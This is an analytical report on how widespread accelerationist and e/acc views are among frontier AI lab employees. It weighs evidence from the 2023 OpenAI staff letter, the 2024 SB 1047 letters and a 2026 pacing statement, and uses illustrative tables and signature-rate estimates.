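# How Widespread Are Accelerationist Views Among AI Lab Employees? The Evidence and Its Limits

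## What counts as an accelerationist view, and whose views are being counted

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees have a good deal of influence over what gets built and how quickly, and outsiders disagree about what they want. Some people think most of them are accelerationists, roughly, people who want AI built as fast as possible without government interference. One claim from 2023 was that nearly all of OpenAI's staff held this view. Others point to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which more than 1,000 lab employees asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development.

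Nobody knows what share of AI lab employees hold accelerationist views. Measuring it would take a survey that sampled staff at random from each company, protected their anonymity and got most of them to reply, and no company or outside researcher appears to have published one. Even the newest evidence is journalism. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. But "many" could mean 5 percent of staff or 60 percent, and two dozen sources are not enough to determine which. Any estimate therefore has to rely on indirect evidence such as staff letters, surveys of neighbouring groups, public statements and political donations, and it depends heavily on how "accelerationist"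 is defined.

### Effective accelerationism

The word "accelerationist" usually brings to mind effective accelerationism, written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the theory behind it that July. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist who by then ran an AI hardware start-up. Verdon had earlier worked in what Roose, in *The Automation Race*, calls an experimental lab at Google. The lab was X, part of Google's parent company Alphabet. Alphabet builds frontier AI, but Verdon worked on quantum computing, outside the part of the company that builds it.

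The founders met in live audio chats on Twitter. In a March 2023 session preserved as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that they bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism. Effective altruism is an older movement that began with evidence-based charity and later became a major source of worry that AI could destroy humanity. In a remark Roose quotes, Verdon said that friends who worked on powerful technologies felt the world saw them as bad people, and that he wanted an ideology with engineers and builders as its heroes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and does not support e/acc, described its appeal similarly to Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, calling it a balm for highly paid researchers who are automating other people's jobs. If both are right, we would expect e/acc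 to attract lab staff, but their remarks don't show how many it did attract.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that are better at capturing and dissipating energy. Beff Jezos and bayeslord use this proposal to explain why life arose, why it replicates, and why intelligence evolved as a faster way of finding resources. They treat companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence because it shifts resources towards organisations that prove useful.

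Beff Jezos and bayeslord base their politics on a theorem in biology. Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. From this, Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society adapts fastest when people can try many different things, and that regulators do harm by suppressing variety and by steering a chaotic system with models far too simple for it. In their view, people should instead help the process along and follow "the will of the universe". They profess no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

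Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* objects that England's theory is speculative, that England does not extend it to economics, and that the argument infers what ought to be from what is. The last objection seems decisive against deriving moral duties from physics, because even if the universe favoured greater energy use, that would not make greater energy use good. The objection weakens the claim about regulators much less, since someone can accept that claim on ordinary economic grounds alone.

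People who count as supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) seem to mean different things by it. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov told the reporter Dodds that e/acc is about solving the problems at hand, and that growth supplies the resources to repair any harm progress does. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, told Dodds that the role of AI builders emerges directly from the thermodynamic will of the universe. The movement also has no membership list. When Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates, looked for allies in it, he found no conferences, meetings or foundations, only memes, blog posts and a loose network of people who had adopted the name.

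Ordinary optimists about technology believe AI will probably do more good than harm. E/acc adds a moral obligation, since its leaders argue, according to Fortune (2023), that pushing technology forward at nearly any cost is the only ethically justifiable course. An optimist can expect AI to cure diseases and still want each new model held back for six months of testing. Most people who choose to work at a frontier lab are presumably optimists of this kind, so a count that treated optimism as accelerationism would include nearly everyone. Rejecting effective altruism doesn't make someone e/acc either. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* criticizes coverage of the AI debate for too often reducing it to those two camps, when a great many people belong to neither.

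### Three positions that can come apart

In this report, an accelerationist view is any of three positions: identifying with the e/acc movement, wanting AI developed faster, or opposing rules and tools that could slow it. People who hold one often hold another, but they can hold any one without the others. The table describes eight invented employees, one for each possible combination, and an invented lab of 100 people in which some combinations are more common than others.

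| Invented employee | Identifies with e/acc | Wants AI faster | Opposes rules or tools that could slow AI | Number in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with "e/acc" in an online profile who wants larger training runs sooner and no AI laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Robotics researcher who likes the movement and wants more speed, but backs compulsory testing because a disaster would set the field back | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
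| Chip specialist who uses the label, finds today's pace quick enough and fights any law that might reduce it | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Designer who took up the label for its cheerfulness, is content with the pace and supports safety rules | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Salesperson who has never heard of e/acc, wants new models to sell and regards regulation as red tape | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Biologist who wants faster progress for the sake of patients, and supports safety rules | No | Yes | No | 9 |
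| Lawyer who is content with the pace but thinks new AI laws would do more harm than good | No | No | Yes | 15 |
| Safety researcher who would prefer a slower pace and supports rules | No | No | No | 65 |

The share of employees counted as accelerationist depends on the definition. In a hypothetical lab of 100 people, 5 identify with the movement, 18 want AI to advance faster, and 24 oppose rules or tools. Of the 100, 35 hold at least one of these positions and 2 hold all of them. Two honest researchers surveying this lab on the same day could therefore report figures of 2 percent and 35 percent.

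Real employees can be just as hard to classify. One OpenAI signer of the July 2026 statement, who posts as viemccoy, addressed a comment to "my accelerationist followers". In the comment, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, viemccoy opposes stopping AI and promises to fight a permanent pause, but also supports building the means to coordinate a change of pace. A count based on tone and associates might include viemccoy among the accelerationists, but one based on attitudes to tools that could slow AI could not.

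The meaning of "faster than now" changes as AI speeds up, so an employee can stop counting as an accelerationist without any change in values. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote, on signing the same statement, about once wishing that big gains in training were easier to find and now rather wishing they were harder. A person's stance on a single proposal is also fairly weak evidence about their view of rules in general, since the lawyer in the table might reject a state bill and welcome a federal one. And supporting pacing, the deliberate control of how fast frontier AI advances, may mean only wanting the option to slow down. The July 2026 signers asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown itself.

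### The workforce

Lab employees include far more people than the researchers who appear in the news. For example, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's workforce using measures that included sales closed per representative and contracts processed. A survey of employees should cover lawyers, recruiters and account managers, while a survey of the people who design and train the models should cover only technical staff. The two groups may well hold different views, and a sample dominated by well-known researchers is a poor guide to what sales staff think. At Google and Meta, it is also harder to decide who counts as a lab employee, since both companies employ large numbers of people who have nothing to do with frontier models.

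The population has also grown very quickly. According to The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, and Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. On 28 July 2026, Andrew Trask counted LinkedIn profiles to work out what proportion of each company had signed the pacing statement. He found 10,473 profiles for OpenAI, 5,567 for Anthropic, and 10,219 for Google and DeepMind together.

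LinkedIn counts can differ from actual headcount because people who have left may not update their pages, and contractors may list the company as their employer. The count looks about right for Anthropic, which reported about 5,300 staff on 30 September 2026 in its registration filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It looks too high for OpenAI. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 people in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year through hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. The LinkedIn figure would be right only if OpenAI had more than doubled its staff in four months and already passed its year-end target.

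Either way, most of today's staff arrived recently. Even if all 770 of OpenAI's employees from late 2023 had stayed, they would make up about 17 percent of the March 2026 workforce, or 7 percent of the July LinkedIn count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that median tenure at Anthropic is roughly nine months. Evidence about what lab staff believed in 2023 or 2024 is therefore mostly about a much smaller group, many of whom may have left.

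### How samples mislead

Self-selection is the distortion that arises when people choose whether to sign, answer or speak. Restaurant reviews, for example, come mostly from diners who had a wonderful or a dreadful evening. Staff who post about AI policy or sign letters are likewise probably those with the strongest feelings about it, and the quiet majority could lean either way.

Preference falsification is when people state views they don't hold, or hide views they do, because of pressure from employers or peers. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon says he opened his anonymous account to relieve the pressure of having to answer for everything he said, and found that guarding his speech had been narrowing his thoughts. People on the other side of the argument guard themselves too. In a copy of the pacing statement's signatory list saved on 28 July, 267 of 1,134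 signers withheld their names (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The views staff hide probably depend on where they work. Anthropic endorsed the statement and its chief executive signed it, so an Anthropic employee who thought it foolish had some reason to keep quiet.

The last requirement is a denominator, the number of people who could have signed, answered or spoken. This number is uncertain for the labs, because 100 signatures from OpenAI would represent 2.2 percent of its staff on the March 2026 figure but just under 1 percent on the July one. About 4 percent of the LinkedIn total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the pacing statement in its first days. The remaining 96 percent include employees who disagreed with it, employees who agreed but feared for their jobs, and employees who never saw it, so they can't all be counted as opponents.

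## The 2023 letter by OpenAI staff demanding Sam Altman's return

The boldest claim about accelerationism inside a frontier lab is that almost all of the 770 OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in November 2023 were "of the e/acc mindset". The board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November, and by Monday night nearly everyone at the company had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The claim comes from an unnamed source quoted in a December article in The Free Press by Julia Steinberg, then an intern there. Her article presented the affair as a fight between effective altruists and e/acc.

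Steinberg doesn't say whether the source worked at OpenAI, or how anyone could have known the politics of 770 people. The number is also slightly off, since 770 was roughly the company's entire staff, including those who didn't sign. And "mindset" could mean identifying with the movement or just liking fast progress. The only support in the article is a remark by Justin Murphy, a writer who calls himself an accelerationist, that Altman was "pretty aggressive with filtering out people who were not aligned with him". But someone can be aligned with Altman without being e/acc, and Steinberg notes that Altman doesn't use the label himself.

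The letter is real, and nearly all OpenAI staff signed it. Companies rarely see that much agreement. If people signed because they were accelerationists, the source was roughly right.

### What staff signed, and how fast

The board said it fired Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. Talks about bringing Altman back failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

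The letter began circulating on Monday, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). VentureBeat reported 505 signatures early that morning and 700 by the afternoon. Between those counts, OpenAI employee Lilian Weng announced about 650, which The Decoder (2023) later updated to 730. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day (*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, The Irish Times, 2023).

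Other final counts are a little lower. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* gives 737 and Gizmodo gives 738. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman, speaking at Davos two months later, recalled "97%/98%". All these figures imply a signing rate of 96 to 98 percent, though the Associated Press couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee. Nearly all the signatures arrived within about a day, at the end of a chaotic weekend.

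In the letter, staff complained about how the directors had behaved. They wrote that the firing had "undermined our mission and company", that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Staff demanded the resignation of every director, the appointment of two new lead independent directors, and the return of Altman and Brockman (Neowin, *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft.

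The signers made no demands about the speed of AI development or about regulation, so the letter doesn't directly measure support for any of the three accelerationist positions. But they did object that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Someone who thought OpenAI's work was dangerous enough might have agreed with the directors. The signers evidently didn't, but that only rules out an extreme view. Many people who want AI to move more slowly would also want their employer to survive, particularly if they think its rivals are less careful.

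### Other reasons to sign

Some staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, whether or not they supported a pause in AI development. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was at risk if Altman did not return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, also mentioned the sale when explaining the revolt on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024).

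Threatening to quit also took little conviction, because the signers said only that they might leave and had somewhere to go if they did. The letter mentions Microsoft's assurance that it had a position for every OpenAI employee. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes Marc Benioff of Salesforce offering to match the pay of OpenAI researchers, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to his start-up Inflection. The directors apparently doubted the threat, as the Financial Times reported that they were prepared to test whether staff would really go.

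Toner said that people inside OpenAI heard early on that either Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. She thought this was false, and neither happened, but she could see why it influenced people who loved their team, cared about their work or didn't want to lose their jobs. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, gave a more flattering account at Davos, saying that employees had pressed for Altman's return because they believed it was right. Altman took the signatures as a sign of commitment to OpenAI's mission. Neither executive attributed the signatures to a wish for faster AI, although both had an interest in giving a more high-minded explanation.

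Some employees would have signed simply out of anger at an unexplained dismissal. The board had accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty and given staff no examples. Toner didn't give any publicly until May 2024, when she said, among other things, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Employees who might have sided with the board on that evidence didn't have it when they decided whether to sign.

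It is harder to tell how many signed under pressure. Toner said many employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, refused to sign and later said there had been pressure to do so. OpenAI fired him in 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said the company had questioned him about his team's loyalty before firing him. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #8* that if refusing to sign carried a penalty, many people probably signed to protect themselves, which would make the near-unanimous approval meaningless.

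Toner lost her board seat in the affair and Aschenbrenner lost his job, so neither is a neutral witness, and neither can say what share of signers were afraid. But the argument doesn't depend on their accounts, because the share sale, the Microsoft jobs and the lack of an explanation are documented independently of Altman's critics. Each was a reason to sign for accelerationists and everyone else.

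### Signers who had opposed Altman or worked on safety

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, is the clearest counterexample to reading a signature as support for e/acc. As a board member, he voted on Friday to remove Altman. By Monday he had apologised for his part in the firing and signed the letter, which called for his own resignation as a director. Anonymous sources had told Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2023), that he and Altman disagreed over how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public. If those sources were right, Sutskever signed despite having been on the more cautious side of an argument about pace.

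Weng, who announced the running count, was OpenAI's head of safety, and she also signed the letter, according to the Sun Journal. At least two of the best-known people who didn't sign, or hadn't yet, shared the signers' main demand. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, publicly called for the board to resign, although his name was missing from a leaked list of 702 signers. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should go but objected to details of the letter, in particular that it didn't, in his view, require an independent new board.

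The firing was also probably not about the speed of AI development. Toner says the directors acted because they could no longer believe what Altman told them. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman attributed the crisis to interpersonal tensions and said it had little to do with technology. He and Toner took opposite sides, yet neither attributes the crisis to ideology. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI*, an essay published three weeks after the crisis, says the story of effective altruists against e/acc arose because nobody would say why the board had acted, and doubts that the story was accurate. Some employees may still have believed it at the time and signed the letter partly for that reason.

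### How much a signature reveals

Signing the letter is evidence that someone is an accelerationist only to the extent that accelerationists were more likely to sign than other employees. Suppose that 30 percent of OpenAI's 770 employees were accelerationists, by whichever definition, and that 97 percent of the accelerationists and 93 percent of everyone else signed. These percentages are invented, but they give a total close to the real number of signatures.

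| | Employees | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | 231 | 224 | 7 |
| Everyone else | 539 | 501 | 38 |
| Total | 770 | 725 | 45 |

Of the 725 signers, 224 (30.9 percent) are accelerationists, compared with 30 percent of all employees. Learning that an employee signed should therefore raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that this person is an accelerationist by less than one percentage point. Accelerationists signed at a rate of 97 percent and other employees at 93 percent, so a signature multiplies the odds by only 1.04. Learning that someone didn't sign would be more informative, because only 7 of the 45 non-signers (16 percent) are accelerationists, but this evidence is rarely available because so few people didn't sign.

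Changing the invented rates makes little difference as long as the starting share stays at 30 percent. In the split most favourable to the source's claim, all 231 accelerationists would be among the 747 actual signers, and all 23 people who didn't sign would come from the other group. Accelerationists would then make up 231 of 747 signers, again 30.9 percent. The share barely changes because almost everyone at the company signed.

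### The best case for the claim

A defender of the source can reply that the starting share of 30 percent was invented, and that the high turnout is a reason to raise it. If people who weren't accelerationists would mostly have refused, then a signing rate of 97 percent means there can't have been many of them. For example, if every accelerationist signed and only half of the others did, OpenAI would have needed about 724 accelerationists to get 747 signatures. That is 94 percent of its staff, which is what the source claimed. If only 30 percent of staff were accelerationists, at least 96 percent of the others must have signed.

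So the disagreement depends on how readily employees who weren't accelerationists would have signed. Some evidence favours the defender. In 2023 a group at OpenAI published a paper on using one language model to explain the inner workings of another. Nine of its ten authors still worked at the company in November, and only five of the nine were on the leaked list of 702 names. That is 56 percent, compared with 91 percent for the company as a whole, so safety researchers do seem to have been slower or less willing to sign. If every accelerationist at OpenAI had signed, and everyone else had signed at the 56 percent rate, the 702 names would imply that about 80 percent of staff were accelerationists.

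Nine people are far too few to support that calculation. The list also wasn't final, and if the count of 747 is right, 45 of the 68 people missing from it signed within hours. Safety researchers had reasons to hesitate that most of their colleagues lacked, since one of their own leaders had voted for the firing and the directors were charged with putting the mission ahead of profit. A recruiter or account manager with no strong views about the pace of AI had less reason to hesitate, and had shares to sell, a job to protect and a guaranteed offer from Microsoft. Most such people probably signed, which would make the rate for non-accelerationists much closer to 93 percent than to 56.

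The defender also has some evidence from outside the letter. Will DePue of OpenAI designed the e/acc logo, so at least one employee was involved with the movement. Altman had tweeted "you cannot outaccelerate me" in 2022, and a chief executive known for releasing products quickly probably attracts people who like working that way. Murphy's remark about filtering would strengthen this case if it were true, but Steinberg reports nothing to support it. The evidence makes it plausible that OpenAI had more accelerationists than a typical technology company, but it falls far short of showing that almost all of 770 people were accelerationists.

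The departures of safety staff over the following months partly fit the claim, although Sutskever, the most prominent of those who left, had signed the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people focused mainly on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized", and he saw the removal of three safety-minded directors in November as the point of no return. If he is right, the company's leadership became less receptive to caution after the letter succeeded. But that change in who held power didn't turn staff who had signed for the money or out of loyalty into accelerationists. The departures would also have raised the accelerationist share only slightly. If 20 cautious people had left the invented company of 770 and nobody had replaced them, the share would have risen from 30 percent to 30.8 percent.

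## The 2024 staff letter supporting California's SB 1047

On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former lab employees published a letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. At least 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill. A signature on this letter is more informative than one on the 2023 letter, which revealed little about individual signers because almost everyone at OpenAI signed it. Few people would publicly contradict their employer over a bill they didn't support. But so few employees signed the 2024 letter that it is very weak evidence of what their colleagues thought.

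The letter is evidence about only one of the three accelerationist positions, opposition to rules and tools that could slow AI, and it concerns only one proposed rule. Someone who wanted AI developed faster could have sincerely signed it.

### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered new models made by substantial further training of these models, at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets removed.

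Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes an AI committed with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit. California's attorney general could have sued over violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power.

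SB 1047's ban on risky releases could have slowed AI by delaying a launch, although the bill did not limit the pace of development directly. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), who had both resigned from OpenAI, disagreed in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. They wrote that developers, including OpenAI, had already agreed to most of the requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. If they were right, an employee who wanted rapid progress could have supported the bill without giving up much speed, whereas supporting it meant accepting some delay if OpenAI was right.

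Employees also had a reason to support the bill that was unrelated to the pace of AI development. Under the bill, developers could not have stopped staff from telling the attorney general or the state labor commissioner about violations or unreasonable risks, or punished them for it. Companies would also have needed an internal process for anonymous reports.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it, although Fortune (2024) reported that he found the endorsement a "tough call". Anthropic's position was less clear. It pressed for amendments, including one clarifying that developers would face no punishment unless their models harmed the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that parts of the amended bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous", but the company concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers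 criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* treats this as apparent support, while Fortune reported that Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Either way, Anthropic employees who signed the letter weren't defying their company.

### Who signed

The signers wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. They called the bill "a meaningful step forward" but didn't ask for slower development.

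Axios reported around 120 signers, while the San Francisco Standard and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gave 113. Late signatures or rounding could explain the gap. The mix of current and former staff matters more than the exact count. When Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among its supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They didn't mention that some signers were former employees, which made the letter look like better evidence about current staff than it was.

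Tech.co quotes the Standard's breakdown of the signers who worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These 37 are about a third of the 113 signers. The other 76 were former employees, anonymous signers and staff of companies that hadn't opposed the bill, but neither outlet reports how many were in each group. Tech.co opens by claiming that more than 100 AI workers had gone up against their employers, which is about three times the number supported by the evidence in the same article. Some of the anonymous signers may also have worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta, which would make 37 an undercount, but probably not by enough to make the claim true.

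The best-known signers are a poor guide to the 37, because none of the six people named by Axios and Tech.co was contradicting a current employer. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Jan Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders had left OpenAI. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose chief executive had endorsed the bill.

Neither outlet explains how the organisers found signers or confirmed where they worked. The count depends on who heard about the letter, which came out 11 days after the legislature finished voting on 29 August. Because they were asking people to contradict their employers, the organisers might well have started with colleagues they trusted, many of them presumably safety researchers. If so, different organisers could have collected a noticeably different number of signatures even if views at the labs were the same.

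### The "Right to Warn" letter

Three months earlier, a much smaller group had published the "Right to Warn" letter. Eleven of its signers were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns about AI risks, and they asked for protection from retaliation. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AI that could do anything a human can.

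Kokotajlo was clearly objecting to the pace at OpenAI. But the letter's main demand was the freedom to criticise, which an accelerationist could also want, so it doesn't directly measure support for any of the three positions.

Seven of the 13 signers gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The other six, or 46 percent, stayed anonymous. That is about twice the share who withheld their names from the 2026 pacing statement, though 13 people are too few for a precise comparison. Since even some employees who cared enough to sign didn't want their names attached, others with the same worries may have decided not to sign at all.

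Platformer judged that most OpenAI employees seemed content with the company after Altman's return, and noted that jobs there were still highly sought after. Both observations are little evidence of whether employees supported SB 1047. The demand for jobs is mainly evidence about applicants, and a contented employee could still have wanted a law on catastrophic risks.

### From signatures to support

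Suppose that a fraction q of a company's staff support the bill, that each supporter signs the letter with probability p, and that nobody else signs. The expected share of staff who sign, s, is then p × q, and rearranging gives

q = s / p

For example, if 2 percent of staff sign and one supporter in ten signs, support is 0.02 / 0.10, or 20 percent. If we know how many people work at the company, we can use the signature count to calculate the share of staff who signed, but not the share of supporters who signed. Since the share of supporters who signed can't exceed 100 percent, support must be at least as high as the signing rate.

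As with the pacing statement, not signing doesn't imply opposition, so the share who didn't sign (1 − s) is only an upper limit on the share opposed.

OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 4,500 in March 2026. If it grew at a steady percentage rate in between, it had roughly 1,400 when the letter came out in September 2024. Given that 15 OpenAI employees signed, the table shows what share of the staff would have supported the bill under different assumptions about p. The top and bottom rows use the 2023 and 2026 headcounts, which are almost certainly too low and too high for the date of the letter.

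| Assumed OpenAI headcount | Signing rate (s) | Support if p = 5% | Support if p = 20% | Support if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 | 1.9% | 39.0% | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| 1,400 | 1.1% | 21.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 4,500 | 0.3% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

In the middle row, OpenAI could have had anywhere from 30 to 300 supporters of the bill. Chance also affects the result, because 75 supporters who each had a 20 percent chance of signing would usually have produced between 8 and 22 signatures. This uncertainty is small compared with the tenfold range that comes from not knowing p.

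We can also estimate the number of supporters without a headcount, by dividing the number of signers by p, the share of supporters who signed. Google DeepMind's 19 signers would imply 380 supporters if p was 5 percent, 95 if it was 20 percent and 38 if it was 50 percent. Meta's three signers would imply 60, 15 or 6 at the same values of p. The companies differed in size, and p probably differed too, since it depends on how many supporters heard about the letter and how risky they thought signing was. We therefore can't conclude from these numbers that DeepMind staff liked the bill more than OpenAI staff did.

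If a bare majority of OpenAI's 1,400 employees supported the bill, only about one supporter in 47 signed the letter. That share seems low if employees freely passed the letter around the company, but much less surprising if the organisers worked quietly and approached only a few dozen people there. Without knowing how they recruited, I don't see how to rule out majority support, although support well below half seems more likely.

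The number of signatures is weak evidence of what employees as a whole thought of the bill. Two hypothetical companies with 1,400 employees each could both produce 15 signatures despite very different levels of support. At the first, 700 employees support the bill, 500 have no opinion and 200 oppose it, but only about 2 percent of supporters sign because signing feels dangerous. At the second, 30 support the bill, 370 have no opinion and 1,000 oppose it, and half the supporters sign.

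Even the lower bound assumes that only supporters sign. That is reasonable for OpenAI, where signing meant contradicting the company. At a company whose leaders liked the bill, some people might have signed to please a manager or a friend. If a fraction f of non-supporters sign, the formula becomes q = (s − f) / (p − f). With a signing rate of 1.1 percent and p at 20 percent, estimated support falls from 5.4 percent to 2.9 percent if one non-supporter in 200 signs.

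### Why employees might not sign

The simplest explanation for why other employees didn't sign is that they never saw the letter or had no view on it. The 11 days between the bill's final vote and the letter's publication left little time to circulate it, and many recruiters and account managers probably never read the bill.

Fear would have kept some supporters quiet. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of millions of dollars in equity unless they gave up the right to criticise the company, a practice OpenAI had dropped by September after a public outcry. SB 1047 wouldn't have removed the risk of signing an open letter, since its new protections covered reports to state officials and internal complaints. More than a year later, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) told Congress that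 AI insiders faced "enormous barriers" to speaking out. It came from advocacy groups campaigning for whistleblower protections, which had a reason to stress the danger, but fear can stop someone from signing even when it isn't well founded.

Other employees may have wanted regulation but disliked this bill. Governor Newsom took roughly that position in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He agreed that California needed safety rules but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering how people would use them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires major AI companies to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks and extends whistleblower protections to their employees (Nolan, 2025). A lab employee who agreed with Newsom on both bills would have wanted regulation but would not have signed the 2024 letter.

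Finally, employees who opposed the bill had little need to act, because OpenAI, Google and Meta were already arguing against it with far more influence than a letter from a few engineers would have had.

### The letters asking for a veto

Most of the organised opposition came from companies and trade groups. NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024) was a letter on behalf of hundreds of venture capital firms. Eight organisations, including the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, signed the letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, also appealed on behalf of its members. These letters don't show what individual lab employees thought.

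The open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* is more useful because individuals signed it and most named their employer. It has 228 entries, mainly from start-up founders, investors and academics. Anyone could add a name through a web form, the page describes no checks, and at least four people appear twice. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, signed as head of his hardware company and wrote that the bill would mostly hurt small start-ups.

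Very few lab employees joined him. The list includes one person from OpenAI, Lukasz Kaiser, one from Google and three from Meta. Nobody on it gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI as an employer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed, but as a professor at New York University.

At OpenAI, 15 employees signed the letter supporting the bill and one signed the letter opposing it. This 15-to-1 ratio would match the ratio of supporters to opponents only if both groups were equally likely to sign. If 20 percent of supporters and 1 percent of opponents signed, for example, OpenAI would have had 75 supporters and 100 opponents. Opponents may have been more likely to sign because they agreed with their employer and so ran less risk. But they also had less to gain by speaking up, and the opposing letter, which emphasized start-ups and open-source AI, wasn't aimed at them. It's unclear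 which effect was larger.

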